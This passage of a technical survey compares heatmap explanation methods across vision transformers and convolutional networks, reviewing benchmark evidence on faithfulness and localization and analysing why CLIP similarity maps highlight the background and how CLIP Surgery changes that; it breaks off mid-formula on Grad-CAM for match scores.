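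The same explanation would fit their finding that Integrated Gradients, which usually gives a grainy map, was the best method when the most important pixels were removed first and the worst when the least important were. If removing scattered pixels hurts the model whichever pixels they are, both curves fall early. Wu and colleagues conclude that the older measures depend too much on the order of removal. Subtracting one curve's area from the other, as Su and Luo do, cancels much of the damage common to both orders and gives a random heatmap an expected score of zero, but it does not make the predictions on the masked images more meaningful.

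Blocking attention to a patch in a ViT removes it more cleanly than painting over it. A black square is still a token that others can attend to, and the model may process it as a dark object. Covert and colleagues block attention to the removed tokens in every layer by setting their raw scores to a very large negative number before the softmax. The class token's output is then exactly what the model would compute from the remaining patches alone. In a model that averages its patch tokens, the average must also leave out the removed ones. Swin is harder to treat this way because it merges neighbouring tokens on a fixed grid.

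Dropping tokens solves only part of the problem, because a classifier trained on complete images has rarely, if ever, processed a sequence of 50 patches. Covert and colleagues removed random patches using several methods and measured how far the predictions moved from the full-image predictions. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions drifted for every method without fine-tuning, including blocking attention. After fine-tuning, blocking attention and setting the input patches to zero did about equally well, so training on incomplete images mattered more than how the patches were removed. The 2020 test removes 10% to 90% of the image, and about four fifths of that range is above one quarter.

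After fine-tuning, the test measures a slightly different model from the one in use. Retraining a classifier from scratch on masked images changes the model more and also lets information leak through the mask. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the classifier can recognize a dog from the shape of the masked area. In Covert and colleagues' retraining test on ImageNette, several methods beat ViT Shapley when the important patches were removed first. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest for small numbers of removed patches, which supports their view that leaked positions had caused the earlier result.

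## Whether transformers give more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks

The claim that transformers are easier to explain than convolutional networks can mean that a given heatmap method works better on transformers, that the best method for transformers beats the best method for convolutional networks, or that transformers rely more on the object itself. Only the first claim has a fairly clear answer. The quality of a given method varies widely from one network to the next, and neither kind of network has a consistent advantage. The most direct evidence comparing the best methods for each kind comes from synthetic images and suggests a rough tie. Evidence on how much each kind relies on the object is limited.

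Some comparisons use a different heatmap method for each network. *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?* (2022) compares heatmaps for art classification and reports that transformers focus more on the centre of the image than on its borders. But it used Grad-CAM for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, attention rollout for DeiT, and a Grad-CAM variant that multiplies each gradient by its own activation for Swin. The difference could therefore come from the networks or from the methods.

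### One method on eight networks

In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues ran the same 13 methods on eight pretrained networks, skipping any method that didn't apply to a given network. They used 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S and made each heatmap for the class the network predicted. Six methods use gradients at the pixels, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the image) and VarGrad (the variance of those gradients). Three alter the image and measure the change in the output. The other four are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, rollout and AttnLRP. Of the eight networks, only ResNet-50 is purely convolutional.

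The table shows how often a heatmap's peak falls inside the object's box (the Pointing Game) and the share of the heatmap that falls on the object's exact mask (the energy-based version). Random maps score about 0.6 on the first and 0.18 on the second.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM++, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share on mask | VarGrad, share on mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
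| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The perfect scores in the first column mean only that every peak fell inside a large central rectangle. On the exact masks, the same maps put about half their total on the object. In the paper that introduced HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues also tested a fixed blob in the centre of the frame, which ignores the image. It came close to the maximum score on the Pointing Game and beat every real method on average precision and IoU, so these localization scores partly reward a map for being central.

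Grad-CAM transfers well from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 on both measures. Its failure on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, is much larger than any difference between those two models. The HiLRP paper attributes the failure to linear attention leaving no final spatial feature map. The benchmark team checked the tensor and found a 7 by 7 map like Swin's, but with flatter activations. Relative to its mean, activation strength varied about half as much across locations as in Swin (0.29 against 0.56, over 20 images). The benchmark team's explanation is more convincing because it is based on a measurement, and it means that a user can't detect the problem by checking the tensor's shape.

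On ViT-B/16, rollout scored 0.64 on the Pointing Game, hardly better than chance, and AttnLRP scored 0.83, below Grad-CAM. The benchmark has no exact-mask scores for these two methods, so the evidence that Grad-CAM beats them comes only from the Pointing Game, the weaker measure.

Gradient methods' scores also varied between models, but they did not divide neatly into convolutional networks and transformers. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 and 0.64 on ViT-B/16, but 0.90 on both EfficientViT models. The HiLRP paper adds ConvNeXt, a convolutional network on which Integrated Gradients scored 0.76. The drop of 0.16 from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt is more than half the drop from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16.

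The team tested how well rankings carry over by correlating the order of the methods on each pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical order and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. These figures may understate the agreement, because eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50 and small differences decide their order. Even so, a ranking measured on ResNet-50 is a poor guide to which method to use on a transformer.

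### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's average of a channel's gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, each with its own coefficient. The coefficient is a ratio of second and third derivatives of the class score. Nishankar and colleagues trace the failure to the ratio's denominator, which can come close to zero on a ViT.

The problem is easier to see in the form that pytorch-grad-cam computes, which replaces the second and third derivatives with the square and cube of the first. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient at one location and $A_{ab}$ for the channel's activations, the coefficient becomes

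$$a_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}} .$$

In ResNet-50, a ReLU keeps the activations from being negative, so for positive gradients the coefficient always lies between 0 and 0.5. But the normalized tokens of a ViT can add up to a negative number. With a gradient of 0.02 and a sum of −99, the denominator is 0.02 and the coefficient is 50. If the sum changes by just 2%, to −101, the coefficient becomes −50, which reverses the channel's contribution to the map.

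Stability tests fit this explanation. Max-Sensitivity, where lower means more stable, was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50. In a separate run on 100 images, the median on ViT-B/16 was 2.0 but the mean was 18.1, because a few images gave extreme values, up to 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to Swin's local attention windows. But the target layer they used on Swin comes after the last attention step, so there is no attention between it and the class score. A simpler explanation is that Swin classifies from the average of its final tokens. Every location therefore has the same gradient, and the product in Grad-CAM++'s denominator equals the channel's own contribution to the score. Because about a thousand channels contribute to the score,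 that product should rarely come near −2. On ViT-B/16, the target layer has to come before the last attention step, so part of the contrast between the two transformers comes from the layer rather than from attention.

### Faithfulness in the same benchmark

The benchmark's two faithfulness measures did not establish whether transformers or convolutional networks get more faithful heatmaps. The average Faithfulness Correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and network, while scores for single images typically varied by about 0.23 around their average. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance, gave p = 0.57, so this measure did not distinguish the methods.

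The settings may explain much of this. Each draw reset 224 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, and a change that small may barely change the output of any network. The test was too weak to tell the methods apart, so the null result doesn't show that they are equally faithful.

The second measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and compares the change in output with the heatmap values. The network that scored highest depended on the heatmap method. Grad-CAM scored highest on the convolutional network, with 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. Saliency, the size of the gradient at each pixel, scored highest on a transformer, with 0.307 on MaxViT-S, 0.138 on ResNet-50 and −0.050 on ViT-B/16. The Friedman test gave p = 0.011 for this measure, or 0.055 after correcting for the five measures in the benchmark.

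Removal scores are also hard to compare between networks because they depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, using different replacements, for example noise, a single colour or a local average. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, and the paper reports the same instability for ViTs. A replacement that disturbs one network more than another would make their scores differ even if the heatmaps were equally good.

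The HiLRP paper compares heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for image regions. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these values was 0.515 on Swin-T, 0.449 on PVT-v2 and 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2. HiLRP scored 0.528, 0.531 and 0.417. The test used only 50 images, and each score has an uncertainty of about 0.06, but the gap on EfficientViT-B2 is far larger. Grad-CAM therefore fails on faithfulness as well as localization on that model. The test included no convolutional networks, so its results can't be used to compare them with transformers.

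### How much weight the benchmark can bear

Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed and networks with about 9 to 88 million parameters, so they claim only the direction of the failures, not their magnitude. For instance, Grad-CAM's lower score on EfficientViT-B2 than on the smaller B1 may partly reflect the difference in network size.

They also fixed the target layer for each network without searching for a better one. The choice of layer and the code both affect the scores. Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run and 0.27 in the 100-image run, which used a different implementation and targeted the last block's input normalization. Rollout and AttnLRP have scores only on ViT-B/16, so the statistical tests exclude them.

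The team also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which may have hurt some methods because a patch that counts against the class then looks as bright as one that supports it. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which has already removed negative values, but Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP produce signed maps. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which ranks 23 methods, concludes that the sign matters more than people had assumed.

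The HiLRP paper's Pointing Game table covers ten networks, but it is not an independent check on the August benchmark. The two papers have the same first author, and for 11 of the 13 methods their scores on the eight shared networks are identical to two decimals. However, the HiLRP paper lists a sample of 100 images for its full grid, while the August benchmark lists 1,000. Grad-CAM scores 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 0.93 on ViT-B/16, a difference of about five standard errors with 1,000 images but less than two with 100, in which case its true scores on the two networks could be equal. The failure on EfficientViT-B2 is too large for sampling error to explain with either sample size. The papers also differ on GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.86 on EfficientViT-B1 in one and 0.64 in the other.

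### The best method for each network

The exact-mask scores in the August benchmark suggest little difference between the best maps for each network. The highest scores were 0.58 on ResNet-50, 0.56 on ViT-B/16 and 0.60 on MaxViT-S. These figures cover only six of the gradient and CAM methods and measure localization. HiLRP can't be added to the comparison because its paper gives no score for it on a convolutional network.

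Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured faithfulness more directly by building images with object parts they could remove cleanly. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Half of the training images had random parts missing, so a bird without a beak was not unusual input for the trained network. This avoids the main weakness of tests that mask pixels in ordinary photographs, where the masked images can be unlike those the network was trained on.

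They scored each explanation on three properties:

- Completeness measures whether the map marks the parts that are enough for the prediction and leaves out irrelevant ones.
- Correctness compares the map's ranking of the five parts with the drop in the class score when each part is removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means the same ranking.
- Contrastivity measures whether maps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing would score 0.5.

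| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
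| ViT-B/16 | Relevance times gradient (2020) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The best methods on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 both score 0.86, and the best on ResNet-50 scores 0.81. When Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and repeated part of the evaluation, the mean score changed by up to 0.039 on the ViT and up to 0.023 on the convolutional networks. The 0.05 gap between ResNet-50 and the other two is therefore only a little larger than the variation between training runs.

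Grad-CAM did worse on the ViT than on either convolutional network, but its mean score fell much further from VGG16 to ResNet-50 than from ResNet-50 to the ViT. Grid size may be part of the reason. VGG16's final feature maps have twice as many rows and columns as ResNet-50's, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps handle small bird parts poorly. Grad-CAM's contrastivity of 0.48 on the ViT means that its maps did not distinguish classes. For the ViT version of Grad-CAM, Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer and colleagues, who applied it to the class token's attention, so the score probably doesn't apply to Grad-CAM on patch tokens.

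The highest correctness score was 0.79 for the ViT (with RISE), 0.75 for VGG16 and 0.59 for ResNet-50. These correspond to rank correlations of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.18, so even the best maps ordered the five parts only moderately well. Rollout's correctness of 0.76 is among the best, but its mean score is 0.52 because the team entered a zero for contrastivity, which is undefined for a map that ignores the class.

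### The claim that transformers have better explanations

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) make the clearest claim of an advantage for transformers. They trained ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T on five image collections and compared seven heatmap methods. Their score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity. Consistency is high if the map stays the same when a flip or a change of contrast leaves the prediction unchanged. Sensitivity is high if the map changes when the prediction does, either because the image changed or because they used an earlier checkpoint of the network.

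Averaged over the two networks of each kind, transformers scored higher in 34 of the 35 combinations of method and image collection. The exception was Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, on flower photographs, where the convolutional networks led by about half a point. The separate networks give a less uniform picture. These are the scores for the two CAM methods, averaged over the five collections:

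| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.5 | 42.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| Swin-T | 66.6 | 55.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.7 | 58.6 |

With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt beat both transformers on all five collections, and the convolutional average is lower than the transformer average only because of ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM, both transformers beat both convolutional networks. Daroya and colleagues also found that convolutional networks had slightly higher consistency with the CAM methods, so the transformers' lead with those methods comes from sensitivity.

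Neither property establishes faithfulness. A map can follow every change in the prediction and still mark the wrong evidence, because the score does not measure whether the highlighted region affects the output. Daroya and colleagues suggest that self-attention's view of the whole image makes explanations more coherent, but they did not test whether it does. The result is useful evidence that transformer heatmaps change more appropriately with the prediction, but it does not show that they are more faithful.

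Differences in accuracy between networks may distort such comparisons. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* reports a trade-off between a model's accuracy and the quality of its heatmaps, measured with a deletion test designed for comparing models. If a transformer is more accurate than the convolutional network it is compared with, this trade-off could hide a real advantage in the transformer's design or create an apparent disadvantage. Daroya and colleagues required each network to average at least 75% accuracy but did not otherwise match the networks' accuracy. The problem matters less in FunnyBirds, where all three networks classified 98% to 100% of the test images correctly.

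### Whether the networks rely on the object

To find out whether a network uses the background, a tester has to change the background and check whether the prediction changes. This test does not use a heatmap.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the background by removing the background objects from their bird scenes one at a time. Removal lowered the class score by less than 5% for 99% of objects with VGG16, and for 100%, after rounding, with both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The networks were therefore equally independent of the background, but the test was easy because the objects were random and gave no clue to the class. The team confirmed that pictures with every bird part removed could not be classified better than by guessing. In ordinary photographs, the background does help with classification, since cows stand on grass and boats on water.

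Training data and the training objective may affect this reliance as much as the architecture does, which complicates any comparison on ordinary photographs. In a small study, the HiLRP team used the same 30 images to compare six public versions of ViT-B that differed in pretraining. They concluded that the pretraining objective, not the architecture, determined which evidence the maps highlighted. A comparison between one pretrained transformer and one pretrained convolutional network would mix the effects of architecture and training.

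In medical images, a network may also use marks left by the scanner or the hospital. Shahi and Bagale's chest X-ray comparison at least uses Grad-CAM for every network, but their description of the ViT's target layer makes its maps hard to interpret. Even with a suitable target layer, a low overlap between the heatmap and the lungs could mean that the network used evidence outside the lungs or that Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence. Only an experiment that alters the X-ray outside the lungs could distinguish these explanations.

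## Why CLIP similarity maps highlight the background

Unlike the classifiers compared so far, which choose from a fixed list of classes, CLIP scores how well an image matches any text. This suggests a simple heatmap that scores each patch against the text and colours it by the result. On many photographs, this similarity map is brightest on the background and darkest on the object that the text names. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the best-known fix changes the computation that the map is supposed to explain.

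### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. In its ViT versions, the image encoder normalizes the final class token and projects it to a shorter vector, the image embedding, which has 512 numbers in ViT-B/16. The text encoder is a transformer whose input is the words with a start token before them and an end token after them. It projects the final end token to a text embedding of the same size. CLIP scores an image and a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them. To classify a photograph, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one with the highest score.

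CLIP learned this from 400 million image-text pairs, processed in batches. With $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{t}_i$ for the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its text in a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau)} .$$

The other half of the loss compares each text with all the images. The cosines are divided by a learned temperature $\tau$, which magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.02, cosines of 0.30 for the right text and 0.20 for a wrong one become 15 and 10, and the softmax over the two gives the right text more than 99% of the probability.

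The patch tokens output by the last block affect neither CLIP's image embedding nor its loss, as in any ViT that classifies from its class token. Training therefore never rewarded these tokens for matching text that describes their part of the image.

### Similarity maps and their reversal

A similarity map treats each final patch token as if it were the class token. With $W$ for the image encoder's projection and $\mathbf{z}_{12}^i$ for patch token $i$ after the last block of ViT-B/16, the value for patch $i$ and text embedding $\mathbf{t}$ is

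$$M_i(\mathbf{t}) = \cos\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{12}^i),\ \mathbf{t}\big).$$

The user turns the 196 values into an overlay as for Grad-CAM, but needs no gradient.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, measured the reversal by subtracting a map's average value on the background from its average value on the object. The result runs from −100% to 100%, and a negative score means that the background is brighter. Raw similarity maps scored below zero on all four datasets and all five versions of CLIP that they tested, two of them convolutional ResNets. On Pascal VOC 2012, ViT-B/16 gave the following scores:

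| Method | Object minus background (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity map | −19.86 | 17.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −14.51 | 17.90 |
| Generic rule (gradient times attention) | +6.76 | 30.64 |
| Partial LRP | +8.88 | 31.73 |

Grad-CAM's maps were also reversed, but those from the two methods that start from attention were not. These two methods trace the score through the class token's attention, so they don't compare the final patch tokens with the text. The reversal therefore depends on the readout, and even Grad-CAM reached a slightly positive score (+1.76) on ResNet-50.

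Inverting the similarity map is a surprisingly strong baseline. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) subtracted the rescaled map from 1, which raised the mean IoU on VOC from 17.46% to 36.32%. The generic rule reached 29.32% in the same test. The improvement shows that the original map contains useful information.

Other groups have found the same pattern. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked the 576 patch tokens of a ViT-L/14 by similarity to phrases from RefCOCO, each of which refers to one object in a photograph. The tokens on the object clustered near the bottom. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) also reports low similarity between words for an object and the patches that contain it. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses this reversal to discard some of the image tokens given to LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal assistant. LLaVA-1.5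 scored higher in all six comparisons when the first pruning step favoured tokens with low rather than high similarity to the text, although two of the gains were half a point or less.

Li and colleagues describe the reversal as CLIP preferring backgrounds, but the map can't establish that, because the image's score does not depend on the tokens that the map compares with the text. If the map for "cat" highlights a sofa, that does not show that CLIP used the sofa to recognize the cat.

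### Pooling

In 2022, Li and colleagues blamed pooling, the step that condenses the patches into one vector. They first replaced CLIP's image encoder with one initialized from DINO, whose attention maps follow objects better, and the similarity map was still reversed. They then froze CLIP and trained a new pair of projections, one for images and one for text, on three million captioned images. The only difference between the runs was how they pooled the patches:

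| Pooling | Object minus background (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, as in CLIP | −13.86 | 17.90 |
| Average | −4.11 | 19.14 |
| Maximum of each channel | +16.67 | 35.45 |

The patch tokens were identical in all three runs, so they already contained the information needed for an upright map. The information the projection learned to extract from them depended on the pooling.

Their explanation is that averaging shifts features to the wrong places. For each of the 512 channels, they found the patch with the value closest to the pooled value and checked whether it lay on the object. Compared with max pooling, CLIP's attention pooling moved about half of the channels across the object's boundary when the object filled between a quarter and three quarters of the picture. But the closest patch is a poor guide to where a pooled value came from. If a channel is 10 on one object patch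 and 0 on two background patches, the average is 3.3, and the closest patch is a background patch that contributed nothing. The pooling experiment is more convincing than their explanation of it.

### Query-key attention and the residual connection

By 2023, Li and colleagues had come to attribute the background highlighting to self-attention in the image encoder. They argue that the separate query and key matrices, trained without any supervision of local regions, link patches that don't belong together. To test this, they took the patch with the highest similarity score and measured how much of its attention in the last layer fell on the object. The share was small for most images, but much larger when they computed attention from the value vectors alone.

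The choice of starting patch weakens this test. On a reversed map, the highest-scoring patch is usually in the background, and a background patch that attends to more background is linking regions that do belong together. The test is therefore partly measuring the same reversal again.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, traced the problem to the residual connection. They labelled every patch with the best-matching class name and scored the resulting segmentation. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset that labels materials such as grass as well as objects, the last block's sum of input and attention output scored a mean IoU of 4.4. The attention output alone scored 11.6 and the input alone 0.01. In the last block of ViT-B/16, they then changed the attention and removed the residual connection and the MLP, with these average scores over five datasets:

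| Attention in the last block | Residual connection and MLP kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key, as in CLIP | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone gives about 15 points, and the two together give about 25. Lan and colleagues argue that new attention formulas help partly by making the attention output larger, so the residual connection matters less. On ViT-L/14, where the residual vectors are much longer, query-query attention did worse than CLIP's original attention until they removed the residual connection.

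Segmentation scores don't measure reversal directly. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, did so at each step of the last block. They converted the vectors at each step into CLIP's embedding space and compared them with the text for an object on COCO. The table gives the average similarity inside the object's box minus the average outside it, on a different scale from Li and colleagues' percentages:

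| Vector read for each patch | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the block | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| Attention output | +0.091 | +0.111 |
| Input plus attention output | −0.043 | −0.048 |
| MLP output | +0.002 | +0.013 |
| Output of the block | −0.042 | −0.048 |

CLIP's ordinary query-key attention produces a map that highlights the object, but the map reverses to highlight the background when the residual connection adds the input back. This is the strongest evidence that attention is not the sole cause. The MLP matters little, since replacing each patch's MLP output with the average over all patches left the gap between object and background similarity at −0.046 on ViT-B/16.

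The similarity map is more reversed for the sum of the attention output and the residual than for either part alone. This can happen because cosine similarity ignores the length of each vector, but length affects the direction of their sum. Suppose the text points along (1, 0) and the attention outputs are (1, 1) on the object and (1, 2) on the background, with cosines of 0.71 and 0.45. If the residual vectors are (0, 5) and (0, 1), neither resembles the text, but the sums (1, 6) and (1, 3) have cosines of 0.16 and 0.32. The object now scores lower than the background because its residual vector is longer. Liu and colleagues locate the reversal at the addition, but they do not test whether longer residual vectors on objects cause it.

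### Shared features, high-norm tokens and weak training signals

Raw maps also contain bright spots in places unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues compared the maps for real labels with the map for an empty string and found much the same spots in both. They conclude that many of CLIP's features respond to any text. This explains the spots better than it explains why the maps highlight the background, and they don't report testing whether removing the shared features is enough to make a raw map highlight the object instead.

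The high-norm tokens that disturb attention maps are another possible cause. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, tested how well the similarity between two patch tokens predicts that the patches show the same kind of thing. In ViT-B/16 this ability fell sharply over the two layers before the final one, while the match between patches and class names barely improved. In the same layers, nearly all patches attended to a few high-norm tokens. These tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with one another across positions, layers and images, so Zhou and colleagues think they act mainly as a constant offset that helps the image match text. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work that describes nearly the opposite, a final layer that spreads its attention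 too broadly. Both patterns would make patches more alike and the map noisier, but neither explains why the background would score higher than the object.

Lee and Choi attribute the background highlighting to training. The gradient that reaches a patch token is roughly proportional to the class token's attention to it, and they argue that object tokens receive a weaker gradient and so stay further from the text. The TraceCLIP results fit this poorly. On ViT-B/16, value vectors from the last block showed no gap between object and background (0.000), but the gap was +0.275 after Liu and colleagues weighted each head's values by the class token's attention. This suggests that the class token attends to useful object patches, at least in the last block.

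Lee and Choi also found that the text's end token puts 68% of its final-layer attention on the start token and only 14% on the words that describe the object. They think the resulting text embedding carries too little meaning and worsens the reversal. But every patch in a map is compared with the same text embedding. A vague embedding would flatten the differences between patches, and it is hard to see why one would favour the background.

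### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery is the repair that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses CLIP's existing weights without training and makes three changes.

The first replaces query-key attention with value-value attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V ,$$

where $s$ is the attention layer's scaling factor. Each token then draws mainly on tokens with similar content. Li and colleagues write that a token is always most similar to itself, which holds for cosine similarity. The formula uses dot products, so a token can still attend more to a neighbour with a longer value vector.

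Making this change in many blocks would disrupt everything computed afterwards, so the method leaves the original path unchanged and adds a second one. The second path starts with the input to block 7. For each block from 7 onwards, it applies value-value attention to the block's input from the original path and adds the result to its running total. It leaves out the MLPs because their outputs were further from the correct text than the attention outputs.

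The last change subtracts what all the texts have in common. Li and colleagues define it channel by channel, but adding up the channels reduces it to

$$S_i(\mathbf{t}) = M_i(\mathbf{t}) - \sum_{\mathbf{t}'} p(\mathbf{t}')\,M_i(\mathbf{t}') ,$$

where $M_i$ now comes from the second path and $p(\mathbf{t}')$ is a softmax over the image's scores for all the candidate texts. They use a mild softmax, so the sum is close to a plain average. With only one text, the formula would give zero everywhere, and the method then subtracts the map for an empty string. For example, if "cat" scores 0.20 on the cat and 0.24 on the wall, and the empty string scores 0.15 and 0.22, the differences are 0.05 and 0.02, and the cat becomes the brighter of the two.

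On VOC with ViT-B/16, CLIP Surgery raised the object-minus-background score from −19.86% to 41.64% and the mean IoU from 17.36% to 55.78%. Li and colleagues tested the parts on PASCAL Context, which has labels for surroundings as well as objects:

| Version | Object minus background (%) |
|---|---|
| Original similarity map | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last block only | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in several blocks, no second path | −7.73 |
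| Second path with attention and MLPs | 32.30 |
| Second path with MLPs only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention only (full method) | 34.32 |

Changing only the last block produced about 90% of the improvement. The full method scores 34.32% with the subtraction and, in a separate comparison, 31.15% without it, so subtracting the shared features adds about three points. The other modified versions in the table may also include the subtraction, in which case value-value attention alone would score somewhat less than 29.13%.

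Value-value attention also increases the attention output relative to the residual connection, according to Lan and colleagues, so its success doesn't prove that query-key attention caused the reversal. The method may not suit every version of CLIP. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that attention formulas of this family perform poorly on CLIP's ResNets in segmentation with many classes. Li and colleagues' score on ResNet-50 rose from −27.88% to 44.60% on VOC, but they tested only one named object at a time.

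### Does a changed forward pass explain CLIP?

CLIP Surgery builds its heatmap from vectors that the original model never computes. The objection is that the map therefore explains a different model with the same weights as CLIP.

Li and colleagues maintain that they are explaining the original CLIP. They copy every parameter from it, and the original path still produces the image's score, so CLIP's ordinary predictions do not change. In their view, methods that add training, extra layers or a second model no longer explain CLIP itself, and this includes their own 2022 method with the retrained projections.

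A network's output depends on how it combines its weights as well as on the weights themselves. Value-value attention in the last block can move a score from −16.73% to 29.13%, so it computes something substantially different from the block it replaces, even with the same weights. The subtraction departs further from CLIP, since it makes the map for "cat" depend on which other texts are on the list, although the cosine similarity between the image and "cat" does not. When Li and colleagues applied the subtraction to the image-level scores, the mean average precision for recognizing several objects per image rose from 47.09% to 52.61% on PASCAL Context, but the resulting scores were no longer the ones CLIP gives.

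Their tests can't settle the matter because they measure localization, not faithfulness. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which proposes a gradient method for CLIP, also draws this distinction. A method designed to gather patches with similar content around the named object can score well whether or not CLIP relied on that object.

The raw similarity map is no more faithful than CLIP Surgery's, however, because it uses patch tokens that don't contribute to the score. Several methods for ordinary ViTs also use quantities that the model never computes, such as LeGrad's separate score for each block.

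An upright map is possible without changing the forward pass. Liu and colleagues isolate the term that each patch adds to the class token in the last attention step:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = W\sum_{h} A^{(h)}_{0i}\,W^{(h)}_{OV}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{11}^i),$$

where $A^{(h)}_{0i}$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ in head $h$, and $W^{(h)}_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. These are the terms the original model adds up. When Liu and colleagues compared them with the text, the brightest patch fell inside the object's box for 65.7% of objects with ViT-B/16, against 19.9% for the final patch tokens. The +0.275 gap between object and background belongs to this readout. It still covers only one block, and it skips the final normalization that the real class token passes through, so it describes part of CLIP's computation and not the whole score.

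CLIP Surgery is a sensible choice for finding an object named in a text. It reached a mean IoU of 29.3 on PASCAL Context segmentation, compared with 22.4 for MaskCLIP, the best earlier method in that comparison; neither method used training. Showing that the original CLIP relied on the highlighted region requires a separate removal test on the unmodified model.

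## Attributing an image-text match to image regions

Other methods trace CLIP's match score back to the image patches instead of comparing the text with patch tokens that aren't used to compute the score. In models such as ALBEF and BLIP, words attend directly to image patches, which gives a separate heatmap for each word.

### Grad-CAM on a match score

To apply Grad-CAM to CLIP, a user replaces the class score with the cosine similarity between an image and a text. The text embedding stays fixed during the backward pass. With $\mathbf{e}$ for the image embedding and $\mathbf{t}$ for the text embedding, the gradient that starts this pass is

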